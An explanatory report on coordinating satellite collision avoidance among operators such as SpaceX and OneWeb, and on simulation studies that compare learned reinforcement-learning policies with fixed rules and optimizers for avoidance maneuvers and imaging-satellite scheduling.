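The most detailed account is a letter and fact sheet that Goldman (2021), SpaceX's satellite policy director, sent to the FCC. OneWeb e-mailed SpaceX on April 1. The next day, SpaceX explained that its satellites maneuvered when the probability of collision exceeded 1 in 100,000. They did so about 12 hours before closest approach, typically with a single burn along the direction of travel. In a call that afternoon, SpaceX offered to move its satellite manually, and both companies agreed to wait for the military's next message.

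No message had come by the second call, less than two hours later. SpaceX wanted to keep waiting. OneWeb needed more time to plan a maneuver, so it decided to move its satellite without further data and asked SpaceX to turn off automatic avoidance on Starlink-1546, which SpaceX did. The next message put the collision probability below the usual thresholds, and it kept falling, but OneWeb went ahead with its burn on April 3. The military measured the final distance at 1,120 m.

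OneWeb's side comes mostly from its head of government affairs, Chris McLaughlin, in interviews that SpaceNews summarized and in remarks to the NZ Herald.

| Point in dispute | OneWeb | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | No response at first, then advice not to worry | Replied within minutes |
| Risk | 1.3% in the first warning | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 during the talks |
| Why the automatic system was off | SpaceX said it could do nothing to avoid a collision | OneWeb asked, so that it could maneuver |
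| Later meeting with the FCC | Made no offer to retract its statements | OneWeb offered to retract them |

SpaceX's account of the automatic system seems more likely. McLaughlin himself first told The Verge that SpaceX had disabled the system so that OneWeb could maneuver safely, and gave the other explanation later. But neither company was neutral, because SpaceX was asking the FCC for permission to lower the planned orbits of 2,825 satellites and OneWeb opposed the request.

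The gap between the risk figures is easier to explain. According to Goldman, OneWeb acknowledged that the uncertainty stated in its ephemerides was too low, so SpaceX gave less weight to the warnings that used them. The assumed uncertainty can change Pc a great deal. In an invented example using the simplified formula, a 60 m predicted miss and a 10 m hard-body radius give a Pc of about 1% if the uncertainty is 50 m, but about 1 in 5,000 if it is 500 m. Two competent teams could therefore disagree about whether the same encounter was an emergency.

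McLaughlin told the NZ Herald that OneWeb's engineers would not accept full automation on SpaceX's side because "we had no idea how it worked". SpaceX had told them the threshold, the timing and the usual type of burn, but this information did not guarantee what a particular satellite would do on a given day. Automation had already worked between the two companies in March 2020, when a Starlink satellite automatically avoided a different conjunction after they had discussed it.

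### How two maneuvers can cancel out

Suppose two satellites will reach the same crossing point at the same height and the same moment. Each can climb by 350 m, as Aeolus did. Their vertical separation at the crossing would be:

| | Satellite B stays | Satellite B climbs 350 m |
|---|---|---|
| **Satellite A stays** | 0 m | 350 m |
| **Satellite A climbs 350 m** | 350 m | 0 m |

Each operator plans its burn as if the other satellite will stay on its original path, and expects a gap of 350 m. If both burn, both satellites move 350 m higher and still collide. Burns that change a satellite's arrival time can fail in the same way, since two satellites delayed equally will still meet.

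Real burns rarely match this closely, and two different burns may well leave the satellites farther apart. But neither operator can trust its predicted Pc without knowing the other's plan. Publishing a new ephemeris helps only if the other operator receives it before committing to a burn. With military screening every eight hours, both operators could commit to burns between screenings, see each other's new paths in the next one, and then both try to correct.

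Turning off one side's automatic system, as SpaceX did in 2021, guarantees that only one satellite moves. It also removes the backup if that satellite's burn fails.

### Dividing responsibility by time

SpaceX reported in July 2026 that it had coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in six months, and that its own satellite moved in most cases. When a satellite passes through Starlink's shells on the way to another orbit, SpaceX typically uses what it calls "time-domain deconfliction". The transiting satellite is responsible for avoiding a collision while the encounter is still far off, and Starlink takes over closer to the approach.

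Suppose the handover comes 12 hours before closest approach (SpaceX has not published a standard time). Before then, the transiting satellite can maneuver while Starlink holds its course. At the handover, Starlink's software checks the latest predictions and moves its satellite if the risk is still too high. The transiting satellite has to stay on its announced path after that, or both could end up maneuvering again.

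SpaceX says this arrangement gives both operators a chance to reduce the risk without having to talk each time. It also suits operators that plan at different speeds. In 2021, OneWeb needed a long time to plan and Starlink did not, so OneWeb could have moved early while Starlink's automatic system stayed on as a backup. But the slower operator would still have to act on older data and would probably make more burns that later turn out to be unnecessary.

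Outside such agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the six months to May 2026, against more than 207,000 maneuvers by Starlink. This gap overstates other operators' reluctance to move, because many of Starlink's maneuvers were to avoid objects that cannot move, its threshold for maneuvering is far stricter than most, and SpaceX says it can't easily count what others do under the agreements. Other operators also have little reason to use their own fuel if they know that Starlink will move.

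### Operators that do not share their plans

All of these arrangements require an ephemeris from the other operator. In December 2025 a Starlink satellite had an encounter without one, and both sides commented publicly. On December 9, a Kinetica 1 rocket from the Chinese company CAS Space launched nine satellites. Three days later, one of them passed about 200 m from STARLINK-6079 at an altitude of 560 km. Thubron's *SpaceX says a near-collision with Chinese satellite shows how crowded orbit has become* reports that Michael Nicolls of SpaceX said nobody had coordinated with existing satellites, as far as the company knew.

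CAS Space replied that it chooses launch windows to avoid known objects, and that the approach, if confirmed, came nearly 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket, when the launch mission was over. Both statements can be true, because a launch company can screen the launch properly and still leave nobody clearly responsible for announcing where each satellite goes next. In a conciliatory reply reported in The Independent's *Starlink satellites almost smash into Chinese ones, SpaceX says*, Nicolls said he looked forward to coordinating future launches and called data sharing between all operators critical.

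According to SpaceX's filing, required launch screening ends between one day and several weeks before the military has cataloged the new satellites and begun screening them. Operators can cover this gap by arranging temporary catalog numbers in advance and publishing ephemerides soon after deployment, but many do neither.

Its other complaints are about satellites that have been in orbit longer. Some operators of maneuvering satellites stop uploading ephemerides for long periods, share them too late for screening, or share them only when they plan a maneuver. Some ephemerides contain absurd errors, such as a suborbital path for a satellite in a stable circular orbit. An ephemeris with falsely small uncertainties may be harder to catch because it looks usable. Sometimes SpaceX has nobody to call, so it moves its own satellite.

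In October 2026 SpaceX said that Starlink satellites had encountered about 650 maneuvering satellites from other operators that year, and that only about half shared their trajectories, Tesla Mag reports. Over six months SpaceX counted around 164,000 approaches within four hours of an unannounced maneuver, or roughly 900 a day. This count measures how often SpaceX lacked warning of a maneuver, and not all of the approaches were dangerous. SpaceX produced these figures while campaigning for more trajectory sharing, and outsiders can't easily check them.

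Companies in the same country also have this problem. In April 2026 SpaceX complained to the FCC that its satellites had made 30 avoidance maneuvers within hours of a launch for Amazon's internet constellation, and that Amazon had shared too little position data, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX, Amazon Clash on Satellite Collision Risks* (2026). Amazon said it had followed industry standards and blamed the congestion on SpaceX's decision to lower its orbits. In a response quoted in Advanced Television's *Amazon Leo, Starlink remain at loggerheads* (2026), Amazon said SpaceX had launched Amazon satellites to a similar altitude in July 2025 without raising the issue. Amazon has since agreed to release the satellites from most of its remaining 2026 launches below Starlink's lowest shells.

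### Automating the agreement

NASA's Starling mission, a group of four small satellites that can plan their own maneuvers, tested a way to replace calls and e-mails between operators. NASA and SpaceX designed a screening service, which SpaceX built. Operators submit their planned trajectories, quickly receive a list of any conjunctions, and can accept responsibility for moving. In the test, Starling accepted responsibility for a close approach with a Starlink satellite, then planned and made the burn autonomously.

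This directly addresses the problem of both satellites dodging, because one side claims the maneuver before either burns. The evidence is thin, since NASA describes only one resolved encounter, between partners that had designed the service together, and gives no figures for speed or failures. Lauri Newman, who runs NASA's conjunction program, notes that operators also use different criteria for reducing risk. At a collision probability of 1 in 100,000, for instance, Starlink would want one of the satellites to move, while many operators would see no reason to. A wider service would also need a rule for when an operator accepts responsibility and then fails to burn. Handing responsibility to the other operator at that point could help.

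SpaceX's data-sharing proposal builds on a free screening service, which it offered in January 2026 to operators that submit their ephemerides, as SpaceX's *Stargaze* explains. These operators would receive warnings about other participants and about objects that Starlink's star trackers had observed. More than a dozen operators had already joined a closed trial. SpaceX opened the platform to outside operators on August 25, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026). SpaceX wants every operator to update its ephemerides hourly, as SpaceX does, and compares this to aircraft broadcasting their positions and flight plans.

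Unlike aircraft, satellites have no global treaty or standard that requires operators to share their plans, Nicolls said in October, according to UA.News. Some operators regard these plans as commercial or strategic secrets, and Tesla Mag reports that others would share them but can't get their government's permission. Most of the satellites on Nicolls's chart of those whose operators withhold data were Chinese or Russian, although some American, European and Japanese operators also withhold it. China and NASA cooperated to avoid a collision in October 2025, reportedly for the first time, but neither shared more than it had to, according to *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* (Sayers, 2026).

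Some operators may also be reluctant to depend on a service that a competitor owns. The US government is building a public alternative, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), which screens operators' ephemerides on demand. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User* describes it as free of direct user fees. By August 2026 TraCSS had 70 pilot users with more than 11,345 satellites. Starlink probably accounts for most of those satellites, so the total is weak evidence of how widely other operators are sharing ephemerides.

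Better tracking can replace only some of the missing data. Stargaze detects about 90% of the maneuvering satellites that cross Starlink's orbits, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceX chiede agli operatori di condividere i dati dei satelliti*. Stargaze can detect a maneuver only after it has started, while an ephemeris can show a planned maneuver a day ahead.

### Does crossing a threshold give permission to move?

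Oktenli (2026) argues in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* that passing a collision probability threshold should not by itself give an automated system the authority to burn. Mediasat summarized this argument. He adds that a burn may surprise another operator, and that automation hides human judgment inside settings someone chose months earlier.

Oktenli proposed separating assessment, decision and authority, though Mediasat credited the proposal to ESA. His proposal would also call for stronger evidence, coordination or a person's approval when the other operator's intentions are unclear. He wants the machine's authority to shrink when data get old, models disagree or communication fails. The machine could then keep monitoring, request new observations, or take only the safest response that people had already authorized for use when data are poor.

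An obvious objection to human approval is delay, and Oktenli concedes that requiring a person to approve every small correction could itself be dangerous. The effect of a delay depends on how much time is left. After a whole number of orbits, a small burn along the direction of travel shifts a satellite along its track by roughly 3 × Δv × t, where Δv is the change in speed and t is the time since the burn. A shift of 1 km takes about 7 mm/s if the satellite burns eight orbits ahead (nearly 13 hours) and 29 mm/s if it burns two orbits ahead (about three hours). The later burn is four times as large but still tiny. Waiting is often worth the larger burn, as the unnecessary OneWeb burn shows, provided the operator still has time to act.

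The two surprise maneuvers that SpaceX publicized in October 2026 fall on either side of that limit. In October 2025 a person on duty might still have approved the burn in time, but in August 2026 even the automatic system was too late to burn. Turning the satellite edge-on was a good example of the limited response Oktenli has in mind, because it made the satellite a smaller target without sending it somewhere unexpected.

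His rule about shrinking authority is harder to apply. Old data, unclear intentions and no contact with the other operator are reasons for caution, but they are also common in the emergencies that most need a quick burn. Such conditions arise often if half of the maneuvering satellites Starlink meets share no information. Payload reports that analyst Dan Oltrogge said Chinese spacecraft entering Starlink's shell "would be unmanageable were it not for automation". Oktenli's system would behave much like Starlink's does now if the approved response to poor data includes a modest avoidance burn. Otherwise, some satellites will wait for permission they can't get in time.

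Oktenli's case is strongest when the other satellite can maneuver, because a Pc threshold doesn't indicate whether it will or who has agreed to move. He suggests that operators exchange this information explicitly, including when each side's responsibility expires. Software could check such an agreement in seconds, without the delay that human approval causes. People could then review the exceptions. If 1% of Starlink's daily maneuvers needed a 30-minute review, the reviews would take about six hours of work a day.

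### What others would need to know about a learned policy

Goldman's fact sheet uses the phrase "AI-powered" when it recounts OneWeb's complaint, but the behavior it describes follows a fixed threshold, a usual time and a usual burn, and could be explained in one e-mail. A learned policy that weighed many factors could respond differently to two conjunctions with the same collision probability, which would make it harder for another operator to predict.

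Publishing the trained network would not help outsiders much because, even if the network is static, they would also need the satellite's private measurements and exact tracking data to reproduce a decision. Operators may also have good reason to keep the policy secret, since a rival that learned that the automated satellite always gives way could stop moving its own satellites.

Other operators would not need to predict an automated satellite's maneuvers if it published its plan early and kept to it. They would need to know when the plan becomes final, how large a burn the satellite may make afterwards, and what it does if messages stop arriving. They would also need to know whether it reacts to their own published plans, since two systems that keep adjusting to each other may never settle on a plan. An update to the neural network could change any of these answers, so other operators would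 need advance notice of it. They would also need a working paging system to reach a person who can suspend the satellite's maneuvers.

Announcements are less useful in the last few hours before an encounter, when a new plan may not reach the other side in time. A simple convention, such as allowing only one named satellite to move, may then be safer than a more sophisticated policy on each side. Separate software could block burns that break the convention, so other operators would not have to trust the policy to follow it. The policy would still need to perform well within that restriction, which may depend on whether the other satellites ever moved in its training.

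## Learned collision avoidance in simulation

Starlink's fixed rules already cope with heavy traffic, so a learned policy is worth having only if it improves on them, for example by using less fuel for the same risk or skipping burns that later tracking would show to be unnecessary. Simulation results so far give little reason to prefer a learned policy to a well-chosen fixed rule.

### Avoidance as a decision problem

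Researchers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process, the standard model of states, actions and rewards, in which the next state depends partly on chance. For collision avoidance, a full state would include the two objects' relative orbit, the uncertainty in their positions, the time to closest approach and the fuel left. The satellite can wait for the next tracking update or burn in a chosen direction by a chosen amount. A simple reward for the whole encounter would be:

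reward = −(a × fuel used) − (b × hours of lost service) − (c × remaining Pc),

where the designers choose the weights a, b and c.

*A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (Ferrara, Schillinger Arana and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that takes as input the predicted miss distance, the uncertainty in the debris's position along its track, the time step and whether the satellite has already maneuvered. Every eight hours, for up to a week, the policy chooses whether to wait or burn. A formula determines the burn itself, so the policy controls only the timing. The study applies no penalty for lost service because it assumes that a satellite can leave its working orbit for long periods.

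### When waiting pays

The burn needed to shift a satellite a given distance along its track is inversely proportional to the time left before the close approach. Delaying the burn by 8 hours therefore makes it 12.5% larger if 72 hours were left, but twice as large if only 16 hours were left.

Let q be the chance that the next update shows the encounter to be harmless. If updates come every eight hours and t is the number of hours left, waiting for one more update saves fuel on average when

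q > 8/t.

At 72 hours, a chance of 11% is enough to justify waiting, but the chance has to be 33% at 24 hours and 50% at 16 hours. This simple version looks only one update ahead and assumes that the required shift stays the same. Better tracking often also reduces the shift, which makes waiting more attractive.

A fixed cut-off, such as "decide 24 hours before closest approach", doesn't account for q. A policy trained on thousands of past conjunctions could learn which kinds usually clear up. It might wait for an object that radars will soon observe again, and burn early for one they rarely observe. The policy of Ferrara and colleagues can't distinguish between these cases because it has no information about future observations. An engineer could also estimate q from past data and put it into the inequality without reinforcement learning.

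### Results against fixed rules

Ferrara and colleagues fitted a simulator to a 2019 ESA competition dataset of 11,155 conjunctions. They trained a small neural network with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. REINFORCE makes actions more likely when the episodes containing them go well. The baseline rule waited until 24 hours before closest approach. The table's last column is calculated from their rounded fuel figures.

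| Test data | Method | Total fuel | Fuel per burn | Approximate burns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Learned policy | 0.7 kg | 2.2 g | 320 |
| Simulated | 24-hour rule | 1.1 kg | 4.7 g | 230 |
| Historical | Learned policy | 0.7 kg | 3.1 g | 230 |
| Historical | 24-hour rule | 0.6 kg | 4.7 g | 130 |

The learned policy used less fuel per burn in both tests but burned more often. On the historical data, which are closer to what an operator would see, the extra burns made its total fuel use higher. Each extra burn could also interrupt service or create new coordination work, and the study does not measure these effects.

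Learning may explain little of the fuel saved per burn. Fuel use in this model is inversely proportional to the time left, so the learned policy, which used 2.2 g per burn, seems to have typically burned about 51 hours ahead. A fixed 48-hour rule would have used about 2.4 g. The model also appears to count one orbit for each eight-hour step, although a satellite in low orbit completes about five in that time, so the fuel amounts are probably too high for both methods.

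According to the abstract, the learned policy protects against collisions at least as well as the 24-hour rule. That is hard to reconcile with a test on more varied encounters, in which Ferrara and colleagues found that the policy moved the spacecraft less often than the rule did when the risk was high and more often when the risk was low.

Kuhl, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide a better test of the baseline in *Markov Decision Processes for Satellite Maneuver Planning and Collision Avoidance*. They generated 90,000 simulated encounters and compared nine fixed cut-offs with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many possible futures before each decision. Their planner has no trained network, but it solves the same problem of when to burn. One version looks ahead to closest approach, and the other looks only as far as the last chance to burn.

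The table gives the average change in speed per encounter, a measure of fuel use, scaled so that the 72-hour rule's average is 100. An encounter counts as harmless if its collision probability (Pc) would have fallen below 1 in 100,000 without a burn.

| Method | Harmless encounters | Dangerous encounters | Dangerous encounters resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn at the first warning (72 hours) | 100 | 100 | 100% |
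| Wait until 24 hours | 133 | 157 | 98.9% |
| Wait until 8 hours | 166 | 312 | 93.9% |
| Best tree search, full look-ahead | 99 | 101 | 99.9% |
| Same search, shorter look-ahead | 94 | 132 | 98.2% |

The simplest rule, burning at the first warning, nearly matched the best planner and clearly beat the 24-hour cut-off. A learned policy may therefore outperform a 24-hour cut-off only because it burns earlier.

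Kuhl and colleagues caution that this result depends on their simulator, which probably understates the benefit of waiting. At each eight-hour update, the simulated debris has only a 50% chance of being observed, and an observation shrinks its covariance by 5% to 30%. Between the 72-hour and 24-hour marks, the uncertainty in its position falls by only about a quarter on average. In a real conjunction, new tracking data would often show sooner that no maneuver is needed. The simulator also produced a much higher share of dangerous encounters, about half, compared with 3% of the conjunctions in the ESA data.

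If 95% of warnings were harmless, the costs reported by Kuhl and colleagues imply that the tree search with the shorter look-ahead would save about 4% compared with burning at once, but would leave nearly 2% of the dangerous encounters above the threshold. An operator might reasonably decide that the saving doesn't justify the risk.

Both studies use simple orbital models. Ferrara and colleagues assume that orbits are circular and that a burn never creates a new conjunction, and they leave out air drag and the effect of the Earth's bulge. Kuhl and colleagues propagate the maneuvering satellite on an ideal orbit around a perfectly round Earth. These simplifications make it possible to simulate many encounters, but they also remove some complications that might give a learned policy an advantage.

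### Choosing the burn as well

Other researchers let the policy control the thrusters. Solomon and Paduraru (2025), in *Collision Avoidance and Return Manoeuvre Optimisation for Low-Thrust Satellites Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to open a gap of 2 km and then return to the original orbit, with four days for each manoeuvre. They tried PPO, REINFORCE and a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each available action and picks the highest. All the policies avoided every collision, but each was tested on only 30 episodes.

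The results for returning to orbit are difficult to interpret. With loose limits, the DQN policy succeeded every time, but those limits allowed the orbit's tilt to change by 57 degrees and another angle to change by 10 radians. Because 10 radians is more than a full circle, no orbit could fail that check. With strict limits, every policy failed every time. The strict limit on tilt corresponded to about 7 cm at the satellite's distance from the Earth's center, which was probably too small to be useful.

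Solomon and Paduraru also left out orbital perturbations and uncertainty about the debris. A collision was certain unless the satellite moved, so waiting for better tracking had no value. They did not compare the policies with the obvious alternative, a conventional method for planning low-thrust maneuvers.

*OrbitZoo* (Oliveira, Dyreby and colleagues, 2025) presents a more realistic simulator. This free training environment is built on Orekit, a widely used library for orbit calculations, and can include drag, sunlight pressure and the gravity of the Sun and Moon. After tuning its physical settings, the researchers compared it with published trajectories of 31 Starlink satellites over 16.6 hours. The average error was 24 m for the best-matching group and 1,925 m for the worst, which could easily make a dangerous encounter look harmless in simulation.

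In the avoidance experiment, the simulation begins two days before a satellite's head-on encounter with debris. Every 15 minutes, a PPO policy chooses whether to fire the thruster, how hard and in which direction. Its inputs are both orbits, the remaining fuel and an estimate of the collision probability (Pc). When Pc is below 1 in a million, the reward function penalizes firing. Above that level, it penalizes moving the satellite away from its normal orbit and leaving Pc high.

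The policy learned to burn early and reduced the estimated collision probability (Pc), even when the researchers added forces absent from its training. With four days' warning instead of two, it raised the orbit by about 3 km, and Pc at the original time of closest approach unexpectedly increased. Oliveira and colleagues suggest training with varied warning times, which might well help. They report no fixed-rule baseline for this experiment. The encounter occurs at about 2,000 km, where there is almost no drag, so a policy that works there could have more trouble at Starlink's lower altitude.

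### When both satellites can move

The other object never maneuvers in these avoidance experiments, so they do not address the problem of two automated satellites dodging into each other.

OrbitZoo can train several policies at once, but its main multi-agent experiment tested formation-keeping. Four satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, had to spread out evenly around the Earth. Each observed the others' positions and lost reward for crowding them, using its thruster or leaving the right altitude. The satellites generally moved apart, but how well they did so depended on their starting positions. Oliveira and colleagues also used formation-keeping as the multi-agent example in their slides for the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference.

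Collision avoidance between operators would be harder because their satellites might not share a reward or a training process. Policies trained together could converge on a convention that other satellites don't follow, such as the satellite arriving from the north always climbing. They would then perform very well with copies of themselves but might fail when encountering a satellite that follows Starlink's rules.

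A useful test would run the policy with partners that behave in different ways, such as one that holds its course, one that burns at a fixed threshold, and one that announces a maneuver but fails to make it. OrbitZoo seems suitable for this. The test should also compare the policy with the simple convention that only one named satellite moves, which may be difficult to beat.

### How a reward can buy fuel with risk

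The weights in a reward function set a risk threshold. Suppose the reward subtracts 1 point for a burn and 100,000 for a collision. Ignoring an encounter then loses 100,000 × Pc points on average, where Pc is the probability of collision, so the best policy ignores any encounter with a Pc below 1 in 100,000. If the designers set the collision penalty at 1,000 instead, the best policy uses less fuel but accepts risks of up to 1 in 1,000. Matching SpaceX's threshold would require a penalty of about 3.3 million points.

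Ferrara and colleagues varied the share of the reward that depended on fuel use. The policy's actions changed little up to a share of 50%. Above that, a smaller proportion of its burns went to high-risk encounters. At 80% and 90% it used much less fuel, and at 100% it never maneuvered, so a policy that does nothing to avoid collisions would rank first on fuel use alone.

Another weakness is that their risk penalty is the same whether the final collision probability is just above the threshold or close to 1, so the policy has no incentive to treat the worst encounters as more urgent. Kuhl and colleagues also use a flat risk penalty of 0.5, while the penalty for a typical burn is about 0.012. If later updates are ignored, their planner should accept up to roughly a 2.4% chance of finishing above the threshold before burning. They warn that too small a risk penalty leaves too much risk, while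 too large a penalty makes the satellite burn in response to every improbable threat.

Penalizing only actual collisions would avoid the arbitrary threshold, but training would include hardly any. Ferrara and colleagues trained for 800,000 episodes by default. If one episode in a million ended in a collision, a run of that length would contain fewer than one on average. Designers therefore use Pc as a substitute, and its flaws affect the policy, including the low values that very poor tracking can produce.

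### Three million clean runs

Rare failures are also difficult to find in testing. If a policy fails in a fraction p of encounters, the chance that it gets through n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, this chance must be no more than 5% at p = 1/1,000,000:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3,000,000.

If one failure occurs, the number of encounters required rises to about 4.7 million. By the same calculation, Solomon and Paduraru's 30 episodes without a failure show only that each policy's failure rate is probably below about 10%. Kuhl and colleagues generated 90,000 encounters, and a run of that many without a failure would lower the limit to about 1 in 30,000.

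Running three million simulations is feasible. If each takes one second, a single processor needs 35 days and 50 processors need less than a day. Engineers can run fewer simulations by generating dangerous encounters more often and correcting for this in the statistics. But one failure in a million is not an especially strict target for a large constellation, because at Starlink's current rate of maneuvers it would mean a failure about every two and a half years.

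The calculation also assumes that the simulator draws encounters from the same distribution as reality. Suppose the simulator uses a position uncertainty of 100 m and the objects have a combined radius of 10 m. A burn with a predicted miss distance of 413 m then leaves a Pc of one in a million. If the real uncertainty is 200 m, the same burn leaves a Pc of about 1 in 6,700, roughly 150 times higher. Simulating another three million encounters would not reveal the error, because they would all use the same incorrect uncertainty.

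Estimates of the uncertainty in satellite positions can be wrong. In 2021, OneWeb acknowledged that its ephemerides understated this uncertainty. Fixed rules also depend on these estimates, so such errors alone are not a reason to prefer them to learned policies. However, once the error is found, an engineer can see which threshold to tighten in a fixed rule, while a learned policy may need retraining and a new set of tests.

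### Commercial "autopilots"

None of these studies tested its method in orbit. There appears to be no public record of a learned policy commanding an avoidance burn in space, although an operator could have used one without announcing it.

Companies are nevertheless promoting the idea of satellites that avoid debris by themselves. Mediasat, summarizing a Fortune article, describes software from the US startup BQP that its founder, Abhishek Chopra, calls an "autopilot for satellites". Chopra says the software can simulate the motion of everything in orbit in less than half an hour, compared with about 40 days for existing tools. BQP says its software is up to 2,000 times faster than Orekit, but in September it gave the figure as 250.

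These are the vendor's claims about speed, and they do not show that the software predicts orbits more accurately or chooses better burns. BQP calls its methods "quantum-inspired", meaning they borrow mathematics from quantum computing but run on ordinary chips. The description does not indicate that the software learns a policy. The software has passed ground tests on a partner's hardware, and Chopra says the next test will be on the International Space Station.

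The case for the product also relies on a doubtful cost figure. Mediasat attributes to NASA an estimate that an average avoidance maneuver burns about $1 million of fuel. At that price, Starlink's maneuvers in the six months to May 2026 would have cost more than $200 billion. The estimate may be right for some large or expensive spacecraft, but it can't be typical of the satellites that make most of the maneuvers. For those satellites, a buyer would need to know how many fewer burns the autopilot makes than a fixed rule that burns early, at the same level of risk.

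## Learned tasking of imaging satellites

An imaging satellite may have to choose its next task hundreds of times a day, and a mistake usually means only a missed picture. This makes learned tasking easier to test than learned collision avoidance, where serious failures are so rare that most simulations never produce one. Much of the research comes from a laboratory at the University of Colorado Boulder. In simulation, the laboratory's learned policies sometimes match a slow conventional optimizer, but a simple rule combined with a shield can do about as well as a learned policy.

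### What the satellite can choose

The laboratory trains its policies in BSK-RL, free software that builds a training environment from Basilisk, a detailed spacecraft simulator. Basilisk models the reaction wheels, battery, solar panels and control software separately, so a simulated satellite has to turn toward a target and hold steady before it takes a picture. The policy only picks the task, and ordinary flight software turns the satellite.

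In the two-camera problem that Herrmann and Schaub used to compare training algorithms, the satellite always points its cameras straight down and never has to send its images to the ground. In their harder problem, the satellite must send its images to the ground and turn to face its targets. It works through a list of 135 targets and can turn toward any of the next three.

The policy's state includes the position, pointing, wheel, battery and shadow information from the two-camera problem, plus how full the data storage is and the positions and priorities of the next three targets. The policy chooses among six actions: charge the battery, slow the wheels with the thrusters, send data to the ground, or photograph one of the three targets.

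Each run lasts 45 decisions. Sending down an image for the first time earns

reward = 1 / (45 × p),

where p is the target's priority number and 1 is the most urgent. Taking the image earns a tenth of that. A top-priority image is therefore worth about 0.002 when the satellite takes it and another 0.022 when it reaches the ground. The small early reward gives the policy some feedback right away, since the next ground station may be many decisions later. Overfilling the storage now counts as a failure and brings a penalty, just like a flat battery or wheels that spin too fast.

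With six actions and 45 decisions, there are about 10³⁵ possible sequences, too many to try them all. PPO, the most reliable algorithm on the two-camera problem, settled on mediocre policies here. The best learned policies came from planning hundreds or thousands of runs with a tree search and then training a network on the results. This method needed the most computing time, and it had trouble on the two-camera problem when runs grew from 45 to 90 decisions.

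### Letting each task take as long as it needs

Herrmann and Schaub's satellite makes decisions at fixed intervals of a few minutes. If it gets a picture after 40 seconds, it does nothing useful until the next decision. Stephenson, Mantovani and Schaub (2025) removed this idle time in *Learning Policies for Autonomous Earth-Observing Satellite Scheduling over Semi-Markov Decision Processes*. Their imaging tasks end when the satellite gets the picture, when the target passes out of reach, or after five minutes, whichever comes first.

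In training, each of Stephenson and colleagues' policies made 7 to 11 million decisions over 11 to 14 simulated years, or roughly one every 45 seconds. At the satellite's altitude of 800 km, an orbit takes about 101 minutes, which allows some 130 decisions at that rate but only 20 at fixed five-minute intervals. They did not run a fixed-interval policy on the same targets, so the gain in images is unknown. It may be close to zero over empty ocean but should be large where targets are plentiful, because a satellite that takes one picture every five minutes can't collect more than 20 per orbit.

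Tasks of different lengths complicate the training. Suppose a satellite can spend three minutes turning to a distant target worth 0.9, or photograph three nearby targets worth 0.5 each in the same time. The distant target is worth more per decision, but the nearby targets are worth more over the three minutes, with a total of 1.5.

Ordinary PPO discounts future rewards by the number of decisions until they arrive, so it treats a three-minute task and a one-minute task as equally costly. Stephenson and colleagues changed it to discount by elapsed time:

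value = γ^(Δt₀) × r₀ + γ^(Δt₀ + Δt₁) × r₁ + …

Here r₀ and r₁ are the rewards of successive decisions, Δt₀ and Δt₁ are the times they take, and γ is a number slightly below 1. Policies trained this way collected more total reward. Those trained with the ordinary version favored high-value targets too strongly, as expected from the example.

The form of the policy's inputs also mattered. One policy received target positions in coordinates fixed to the Earth. Another received positions relative to the satellite, along with the angle to each target and the time left to photograph it. The first did about 20% worse in training, even though it could have calculated everything the second was given. Policies generally worked best with a list of 32 upcoming targets. With 16, the policy sometimes couldn't choose the target that the best schedule would have picked, and 64 made learning harder.

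### Comparison with an optimizer

Stephenson and colleagues compared their policies with a mixed-integer program, a standard way of describing a scheduling problem so that commercial software can search for the best answer. The software had up to an hour to schedule ten orbits. It also calculated an upper bound on the total that any schedule could achieve under its model.

When many targets were spread evenly over the Earth, every policy beat the one-hour schedule and collected about 80% of the upper bound. With fewer targets, the best policies always collected at least 90% of what the optimizer found or showed to be possible. Targets in cities were harder, because the satellite crosses a cluster with far more requests than it has time for and then may pass no targets for half an hour. At high densities of city targets, the best policies collected 77% of the one-hour schedule's total and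 68% of the upper bound. Up to 10% of the images they attempted failed because the target went out of range before the satellite could take the image.

The paper's conclusion gives the largest shortfall from the upper bound as 22%. But the city result is 68% of the upper bound, a shortfall of 32%, so the 22% probably refers to the gap from the one-hour schedule.

The policy takes about 10 milliseconds per decision, while the optimizer takes up to an hour. But if the operator knows the requests the day before, the optimizer can run overnight on the ground, and in the dense city case its schedule would be worth about 30% more than the policy's. Speed matters when something changes after the upload, such as an urgent new request or a missed image. The tests did not measure the benefit of responding quickly to such changes because each run used a fixed list of requests. A satellite that contacts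 the ground every 100 minutes could also receive a new one-hour schedule on every orbit, which would be soon enough for many changes.

The battery is a better reason to use learning, because how fast it charges depends on how the satellite turns between targets. A mixed-integer program can only approximate this effect, while a policy can learn it from the simulator. Stephenson and colleagues also trained policies for the version of the problem that includes the battery, but had no optimizer to compare them with.

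### Scheduling a whole constellation

Each Colorado policy controls one satellite. *On the Role of AI in Managing Satellite Constellations* (Stock, Fraire and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a single network that schedules up to 100 satellites from the ground. The European Space Agency funded the project.

The network receives every satellite's battery level, memory use and sunlight, along with any target or ground station in view. For each satellite, it chooses one of four actions: do nothing, collect data, send data down, or collect and send at once. The reward rises when satellites collect and deliver data, and falls when batteries run flat, memories fill up, or two satellites try to use the same target or station. With 100 satellites, there are up to 4¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) combinations of actions at each step, although most satellites have fewer than four options at any moment.

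Stock and colleagues compared PPO with simulated annealing, an optimization method that makes random changes to a schedule, keeping improvements and sometimes accepting a worse schedule to avoid getting stuck. The two methods did about equally well on small problems. With 50 and 100 satellites, simulated annealing earned higher rewards, ran faster and gave more consistent results. In their abstract, Stock and colleagues nevertheless credit RL with "enhanced flexibility, scalability, and generalizability".

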